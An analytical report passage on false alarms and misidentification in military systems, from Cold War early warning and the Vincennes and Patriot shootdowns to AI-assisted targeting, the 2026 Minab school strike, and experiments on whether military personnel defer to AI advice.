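They may be right to believe it, if an attack really is that likely. But threat can make people overestimate the danger. If leaders put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 1,000, a warning will leave them 91 percent sure of an attack when they should think it about as likely as not. A crisis may also produce more false alarms than usual, as in Schelling's example of the seagull mistaken for a bomber.

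A second sensor helps a great deal if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. If another sensor, equally accurate and independent, shows nothing during the crisis, the chance of attack falls from 91 to about 9 percent. The American system used this principle by combining satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, with radars, which detect the missile itself. In 1979 the extra screens at SAC and the Pentagon gave no such protection, because NORAD's computers sent the false attack to all of them. Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles worked much like a second sensor, since a real attack would probably have looked quite different.

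### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

A government can wait out a doubtful alarm more easily if it knows that it could still retaliate after being hit. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American missiles might kill them before they could give an order, so they built *Perimeter*, a partly automatic system for launching a nuclear strike after the leadership had been killed.

In Hoffman's account, Soviet leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It would then check whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and whether contact with the leadership had been lost. If both were true, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The designers also considered a version that needed no people, but the Soviet Union did not build it. The system went into service in the mid-1980s,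 and in 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces said it still existed.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning can switch Perimeter on and wait, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. If the warning is false, no bombs fall and Perimeter does not launch. Perimeter could also discourage an American first strike, much as missiles on submarines do, but only if the Americans knew about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret. The American public learned of it only in 1993, from Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command.

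Blair was uneasy that Perimeter relied so heavily on automation and left the launch to so few people. A nuclear accident during a breakdown in communications might look like an attack, and the officers in the bunker would have nobody to ask. Leaders would also switch the system on in a crisis, when such a mistake would be hardest to recognise. Perimeter therefore makes a false alarm less dangerous while the leaders are alive and in contact, but much more dangerous if they lose contact for a reason other than an attack. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable its sensors and communications are, which Russia has not disclosed.

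### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar and computers that could track many aircraft at once and guide missiles toward them. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of the claim, often made, that Aegis had correct information about the airliner and the crew got it wrong.

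Aegis measured the flight correctly. Its tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. They also show that the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signals, sent the code assigned by air traffic control, in a mode used by civilian aircraft. But military aircraft could use that mode too, and Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft. Its radar did not show the operators how big the aircraft was. Following standing instructions, one operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy".

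A second signal then misled the crew. An operator briefly saw a military code that they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had just left. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the IFF equipment did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, so it was still receiving codes from aircraft around the airfield. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large screens used by the captain, Will Rogers.

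Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was directing a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and equipment fell to the floor. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The crew radioed repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening on the emergency frequency. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but waited until it was about ten.

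Shortly before Rogers fired, an operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending toward the ship. The operator's display would have shown it climbing, as would the console of Rogers's adviser on air defence, who passed the report on without checking and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens could not show altitude. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two of the crew had correctly identified the aircraft as a regular passenger flight, and the frigate's captain had judged that it was no threat.

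A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the US Navy suggested that the operator had been affected by *scenario fulfilment*, in which people under stress unconsciously distort what they see to fit what they expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. These reasons made it reasonable to think that an unknown aircraft might be hostile, but they don't explain how a climbing aircraft came to look as if it were diving.

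The explanation may be simpler. Fogarty thought that the operator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. The tapes also suggest a possible mix-up of aircraft. The ship first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the airliner's number soon changed to 4131. Two minutes before the shooting, one of the crew called up the data for 4474 for five seconds. By then that number belonged to a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Several of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 or 450 knots, although Aegis put its speed at about 380. Fogarty ruled out a confusion of tracks on the data link between ships, but did not discuss this match in speeds. The crew's memories are unreliable evidence in any case. One of them recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck.

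Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis's data. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the false report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have settled the matter, since a hostile aircraft could attack from that height too. All three, who were judging their own forces, found that Rogers had acted reasonably. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters at the time, although its crew had said in radio warnings that it was in international waters.

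### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's missile-defence system, made the opposite kind of mistake during the invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's display showed a British Tornado bomber, descending toward its base in Kuwait, as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, believed the display, and fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

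The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several faults combined. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could check only one of the two IFF codes in use, because nobody had loaded the other. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of nearby aircraft. Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering the many types found worldwide although Iraq was the only enemy, and the Tornado's descent fitted them.

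The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. Their practice had focused on recognising threats in general and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. If they had waited a little longer, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had broken the standard launch procedures. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings (Ricks 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The published summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft, so it is harder than in the case of the Tornado to say how far the crews were at fault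 or how long they had to decide.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defence, found that Patriot had done its main job well. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But the system ran largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack, and this war had only nine such missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms for the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong.

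The board recommended giving operators more control over the system. That might have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down trusted a wrong display. But the crew of the *Vincennes* already had control, and they overrode correct data, mostly without noticing. They needed someone to check the altitude and enough time to do it, and more freedom to question the machine would not have helped them.

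## How AI speeds up the choice of targets, and the strike on the school in Minab

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had to decide within minutes because something seemed to be flying at them. The staff who plan an air campaign may also have little time to check a building, even though it stays where it is. Software now finds targets faster than people can examine them, and commanders want to strike as many as possible before the enemy can recover or hide.

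### A target's path through Maven

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built for Project Maven. It combines satellite images, radar data, informants' reports and existing target lists. Officers plan strikes in it by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

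Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher behind a fuel depot. An image-recognition model, trained on labelled pictures, marks the vehicle and scores how likely it is to be a launcher. Staff decide how high the score must be before they see the detection. A lower threshold finds more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers. The software can then add other military data about the location, such as radio signals or an old database entry. If an officer finds the result convincing, they propose the vehicle as a target.

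Maven can rank a target against others and suggest how to hit it, including the munition and fuel the mission will need. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude can scan and summarise documents about the site. People then review the proposal, and a commander approves or rejects it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in the war against Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

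Analysts usually choose a known military base more slowly. They list it in advance as a *deliberate target*, often years before any war. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps such a list for Iran, and military lawyers examine it. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally look at each site again in the day or two before a strike and, if something seemed odd, ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that nobody may look at a listed site again until commanders consider striking it.

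In Pentagon tests, Maven's image recognition identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier cited by Air Force Times. Image recognition has improved since then. But even a system that detected buildings perfectly would not show that a building had become a school, unless someone had designed it to look for signs of that.

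### Twenty reviewers and a thousand targets

US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran, a pace that can leave little time for review. AI was part of the reason for the number, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets. If there were 20 reviewers, each had 50 targets and, working 24 hours without rest, 28.8 minutes for each one. If they worked twelve-hour shifts, they had 14.4 minutes.

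The figure of 20 is a guess, but it has some basis. *Building the Tech Coalition* (CSET, 2024) reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises to match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 decisions about targets in an hour. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

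How many mistakes get through depends on three quantities. Let *N* be the number of proposed targets, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch:

wrong sites struck = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

If 1 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those ten errors, the military strikes two wrong sites. If haste cuts the share they catch to 50 percent, it strikes five. If software makes the list ten times longer while the error rate stays the same and reviewers still catch 80 percent, it strikes 20. Faster targeting doesn't have to kill more people by mistake, but the error rate has to fall as fast as the list grows, so a list ten times longer would need an error rate one-tenth as high.

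The weak point of this calculation is *c*, because the success of a review depends on more than time. In 1979 the extra screens at the Pentagon could not show that the attack on NORAD's screens was false, because the same computers fed them all. A reviewer who has half an hour with the old photograph that misled the first analyst has much the same problem, and could learn more from five minutes with a new one.

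The pace of the first day was also unusual. According to Klare, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. At that rate, the same 20 people would have 84 minutes for each target. Analysts had also listed many of the first day's targets long in advance, so they could have checked them in the weeks before the war.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used at least two decision-support systems to propose targets in Gaza. *Gospel* recommends buildings and other structures. The military has said publicly that it uses Gospel to produce targets quickly and that an analyst checks each recommendation. *Lavender*, which deals with people, is far more controversial.

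Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an article in +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said the system learned from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Changing phones often, or belonging to a messaging group with a known militant, could raise a person's score. The length of the list of suspected militants depended on the cut-off score officers chose, and at one point it held as many as 37,000 people. One officer said the training data had included civil defence workers, whose communication patterns can resemble those of militants.

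The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90 percent were right, and then let staff rely on the list. They then spent about 20 seconds on each junior militant before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that speed, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, and checking the target's sex would remove only the women among them.

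The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Its claim that it does not use AI to identify militants is hard to reconcile with a talk in February 2023, which the Guardian also reported. In it, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained how his team had used machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas, starting from known ones.

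The dispute over the 20 seconds is harder to settle, because the officers spoke anonymously and the military has released no records of review times. Outsiders can't tell how common such short reviews were. The two accounts could both be accurate, since the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. Twenty seconds might also have been only the last stage of a longer process. But the officers' account is specific, and several of them told much the same story.

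The officers also described pressure from superiors, who shouted at them for more targets. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative when the number of attacks fell. A system that scores everyone makes it easy to find more targets, because lowering the cut-off yields more names, whereas an analyst who builds each case by hand eventually runs out of evidence.

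### When every strike is lawful

Faster targeting may increase destruction even if reviewers make no mistakes. Yahli Shereshevsky, of the University of Haifa, and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that it threatens restraint. In their account, armies leave many lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, and many others only because they have not found them or cannot strike them all. AI removes much of the second limit. If hatred between the two sides has weakened the first, the army will strike much closer to the legal maximum.

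*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Over a year, the AI system would find 18,250, more than 180 times as many. These figures are hypothetical, but Aviv Kochavi, who headed Israel's military until January 2023, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

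The law does little to limit the total number of civilian deaths, because commanders judge proportionality separately for each attack. Suppose each strike on Shereshevsky's two lists is expected to kill two civilians, and that this is not excessive for any of the targets. Striking everything on the shorter list would kill 200 civilians in a year, and striking everything on the longer one would kill 36,500, without any commander necessarily breaking the rule. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter proportionality limits for strikes that rely on AI targeting systems.

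Shereshevsky stresses that the argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies would destroy as much without AI. History gives some support to the idea that they would. Bomber Command burned German cities without software, and Russian forces ruined much of Grozny in the winter of 1999–2000 and of Mariupol in 2022, largely with shells and bombs. An army willing to flatten a whole district does not need a list of the buildings in it. The argument therefore applies best to armed forces whose procedures require an identified target for each strike, because a shortage of targets can stop their bombing.

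Israel's air force is one of these, and its strikes did speed up. The Guardian reported that Israel struck 5,000 to 6,000 targets during the 51 days of the 2014 war in Gaza, and 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, a rise from roughly 110 targets a day to about 430. But Israel's war aims and its rules for strikes had also changed. After Hamas and other groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October, the government aimed to destroy Hamas. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that on 7 October the military had also given mid-ranking officers authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike on many more kinds of target. The looser rules might have produced most of the increase without AI, although officers could not have used them so fully without a supply of targets. To separate the effect of the software from that of the rules,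 researchers would need to compare the same army, under the same rules, with and without the software.

### The strike of 28 February 2026

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the schoolyard. These details come from a CNN report, as summarised by Yuan (2026) for China's state news agency Xinhua. The school could also be found without satellite images, since it had a website and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

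The US military's records still listed the school as part of the base. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the military uses to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the MIDB as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. According to The New York Times (2026), Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases and had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

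Time pressure then removed the best chance to find the mistake. According to CNN, as Yuan relays it, senior Pentagon officials pressed officers to supply targets quickly, both in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts therefore first updated the entries on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile weapons that most threatened US forces. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged, some with information ten years old. Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Two sources told Cohen that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

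It made sense to update the information on mobile weapons first, since they could move and could kill American troops. But the military then also struck sites whose information it had not updated. A naval compound could not move, and the United States and Israel had chosen when to start the war. Delaying the strikes on unverified buildings by a few days would have lost some surprise, but it is hard to see any other disadvantage.

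Two other safeguards may have failed. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether CENTCOM used it, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. The Pentagon had also cut by 90 percent the teams that help commanders avoid harming civilians, NPR reported in an article on Michigan Public's website (2026). These teams might have noticed a school on the list, but nobody has shown that they would have examined this site.

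The strike came at about 10:45 in the morning. Three missiles hit the compound in quick succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*. At least one of the missiles was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US warships and submarines carry.

Counts of the dead differ. In March Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students had been killed, according to Reuters (2026). NPR reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and the Washington Post reported at least 175 in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The highest exact figure, 182, comes from Iranian state media, which counted 168 children and 14 adults. By November Iran's Press TV was giving 168 as the total, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US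 Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The figure of 168 seems to have begun as a count of the children and later become a count of everyone killed. The later version is probably more accurate, because press accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry also put the number of children at 123 or more. The Los Angeles Times had earlier estimated about 120.

### What investigators have and have not said

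The US government has published no findings on the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In March an unnamed US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said on television only that the military was still investigating and that it never targets civilians. In July Trump said it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. He also suggested that AI might have generated images of American missile fragments at the site.

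Within a week of the strike, the military had already finished the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Sources told Cohen that Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such an assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. That assessment infuriated Hegseth and the White House, and the head of the DIA later lost his job.

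A US official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, that an independent inquiry under a general from outside CENTCOM was meant to replace the third stage and the two could not run together. Another of Cohen's sources insisted that they could. Either way, CENTCOM restricted the inquiry's findings to a handful of officers, although others who were still choosing targets in Iran might have used them to avoid the same mistake.

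The general submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. CENTCOM kept it, and the same official said the command needed to look further into failures that went back years. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in a letter to Hegseth and CENTCOM's commander, and lawmakers repeated the demand in public on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By early December 2026 the Pentagon had still not published the report.

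The public knows the report's contents mainly through a Bloomberg investigation in September, which drew on officials involved in the inquiry. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, they described a chain of failures: old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the same investigation, adds staffing cuts. Bloomberg's sources may have seen the evidence, but they chose what to pass on. Without the report, readers cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to each failure.

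On 17 September, Chennamkulath's newspaper, the New Indian Express, reported that UN-backed experts had cited possible US war crimes in strikes on Iran. This broad finding is the only one from the United Nations side so far. Such experts can collect evidence and recommend prosecutions, but they cannot convict anyone. In November, according to Sputnik, Iran began legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the Minab strike.

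A violation of the law of armed conflict would be easier to prove than a war crime, which generally requires intent. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows that planners did not take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong because the site was fixed, the information was public and the databases carried warnings. Someone who honestly believes that a school is a naval building does not intend to attack children, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, such as ignoring a warning that the data are old, can be enough for a war crime. One expert in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) pointed out in March that nobody outside the military knew its rules of engagement, so commanders might have knowingly accepted the danger to a school to hit something beside it. Later reports all describe the strike as a mistake.

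### Over-reliance on AI or human error

In March, before the inquiry had reported, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information, and that even an internet search could have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times much the same. They want software to check every target against services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine.

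Palantir also rejects the blame, saying there was no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven's image recognition probably did not mistake the school for a naval base, since every detailed account traces the error to a database entry that people had made years earlier and not corrected. But the software may still have contributed to the disaster even if it worked as designed. Bloomberg reported that the inquiry criticised how far the military relied on AI, which faults the users as much as the product.

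That reliance could have contributed to the strike in two ways. A target that appears on a modern screen with a priority and a weapon already assigned may look verified, even when its underlying entry is ten years old. This would be automation bias, although no published evidence shows what the reviewers of the Minab site saw or thought. AI may also have contributed by increasing the number of targets. If the military had been able to strike only 100 sites on the first day, analysts might have rechecked a low-priority naval compound before it was hit. But the site was probably already on CENTCOM's list, and the US military planned very large opening attacks long before Maven. In 2003 it fired hundreds of cruise missiles at Iraq in a single night.

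Reports about Claude's role conflict. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but not to draw up target lists. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how its models could be used, so the source had a reason to play down Claude's part. The Next Web reports that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Nobody has published evidence that Claude proposed the school as a target or summarised documents about it.

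The military may be unable to settle the question from its own records. After a US strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed a man, Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, asked whether AI had helped to select the target. A military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning. If the same is true of Minab, investigators would have to depend on what the staff remember.

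The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof thinks that people who debate whether AI or human error was to blame for the Minab strike overlook the Pentagon's responsibility for both. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she compares the strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan. In 2015 US forces attacked a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 they misidentified and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The United States called each a tragic accident or mistake.

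An even closer precedent is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency nearby, but had located it wrongly on a map. The military databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer had doubted that the building was the right one, but the strike went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

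People made all of those errors without modern AI, so the one in Minab could have happened without it too. But the Belgrade embassy error involved the only target the CIA had proposed in that war, and NATO planners had far fewer sites to check each day. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. If so, the military bought software that multiplied the number of targets after it had lost many of the people who knew how to check them.

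## Whether people correct the machine: experiments with military personnel

Even in a short-staffed targeting cell, someone still has to approve each target, and many critics expect that person to approve whatever the software proposes. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may choose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will approve targets with little scrutiny. Shereshevsky, who has tested this assumption, complains that scholars repeat it so often without evidence that it may become conventional wisdom.

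Experiments that give people right and wrong advice and record how they respond are more informative about whether people correct the machine than surveys of trust. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes an October 2023 survey in which officers at two US war colleges rated, on a five-point scale, their trust in a new AI-enhanced technology in a hypothetical war. An officer could give the lowest score and still approve a bad target at the end of a long shift. In the experiments with military participants, people mostly resisted or ignored the machine, although the conditions were very different from war.

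### Errors of commission and omission

People who rely too much on software can make two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, they act on wrong advice, even when they have evidence against it. The Patriot crew that believed its display and shot down a British bomber made this kind of error. In an *error of omission*, they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. An analyst who would normally notice a playground in a satellite image may not look for one if the software usually flags schools and has flagged nothing here.

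A person who only approves or rejects proposals can do little about errors of omission. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns that AI can determine which options reach commanders before they weigh any alternatives. If the software highlights one building and leaves out a safer target, the commander can refuse to strike the building but may never learn of the other target.

Errors of commission are easier to study than errors of omission, because researchers only have to give people wrong advice and see whether they follow it. The military experiments so far have mostly done this, so errors of omission are largely untested.

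### How cadets responded to wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After some practice, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the picture obscured. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could keep or change their first answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

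In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 percent. But in about half of the rounds the advice was correct, so it could not have misled anyone. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

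The cadets did not necessarily catch the other 92 percent of the AI's errors. A cadet who had already made the same error as the AI had no reason to switch, and the cadets had got only 77 percent of the practice aircraft right.

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45 percent of rounds in both groups. This figure is probably much too high, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The figure for the public is based on 1,592 rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 easy rounds × 4/9 of rounds with AI = 1,560). So it seems to include people who were right from the start and whose answers the AI confirmed.

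The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI system. Kahn and colleagues see this response to testing as a sign of good judgement, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. In the experiment, though, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so an army could probably mislead the same cadets by overstating how well it had tested its software.

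The researchers suspect that West Point's teaching about AI explains the difference, but they cannot prove it, because the public did the task in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people learned about AI in between. Cadets are also not typical soldiers. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

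An Australian experiment found even less influence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play a gunner who protects a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds. In some scenes, a stranger produced either a rifle or a camera, and in others, either a gun or a phone. The cadets clicked a mouse to shoot, and had orders to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some scenes carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions.

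The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. The researchers thought this might have made the labels unnecessary, so they blurred the scenes for the other 27, but again found no effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the full report, gives the rates of correct decisions in the blurred scenes as 72.2 percent with wrong labels, 69.4 percent with correct labels and 66.7 percent with none. Each percentage comes from only about 108 decisions, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points. They had also warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting one mistake.

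The cadets still made many mistakes when they ignored the labels. The researchers' statistical model estimated that, when the footage was clear and the person wore military clothing, cadets had about a 94 percent chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle, but only a 32 percent chance if the person held an oddly shaped camera. The correct decision with the camera was to hold fire, so the estimate implies that most cadets shot someone who was holding a camera. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. Cadets could have avoided many of these mistakes if they had believed the correct labels. Most were confident in their decisions even when those decisions were wrong.

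### Distrust of the machine

A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), gives the clearest evidence that soldiers can trust software less than they trust people. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants in simulated scenarios assessed intelligence about targets that came from either AI or human analysts.

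Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property). Shereshevsky reports that the team found no automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to a proposal because it comes from a computer, but weaker evidence against rubber-stamping. If officers approved 95 percent of proposals from colleagues and 85 percent of those from software, they would show algorithm aversion and still approve most of what the software proposed. The difference between two approval rates also doesn't measure how many of the wrong targets people reject.

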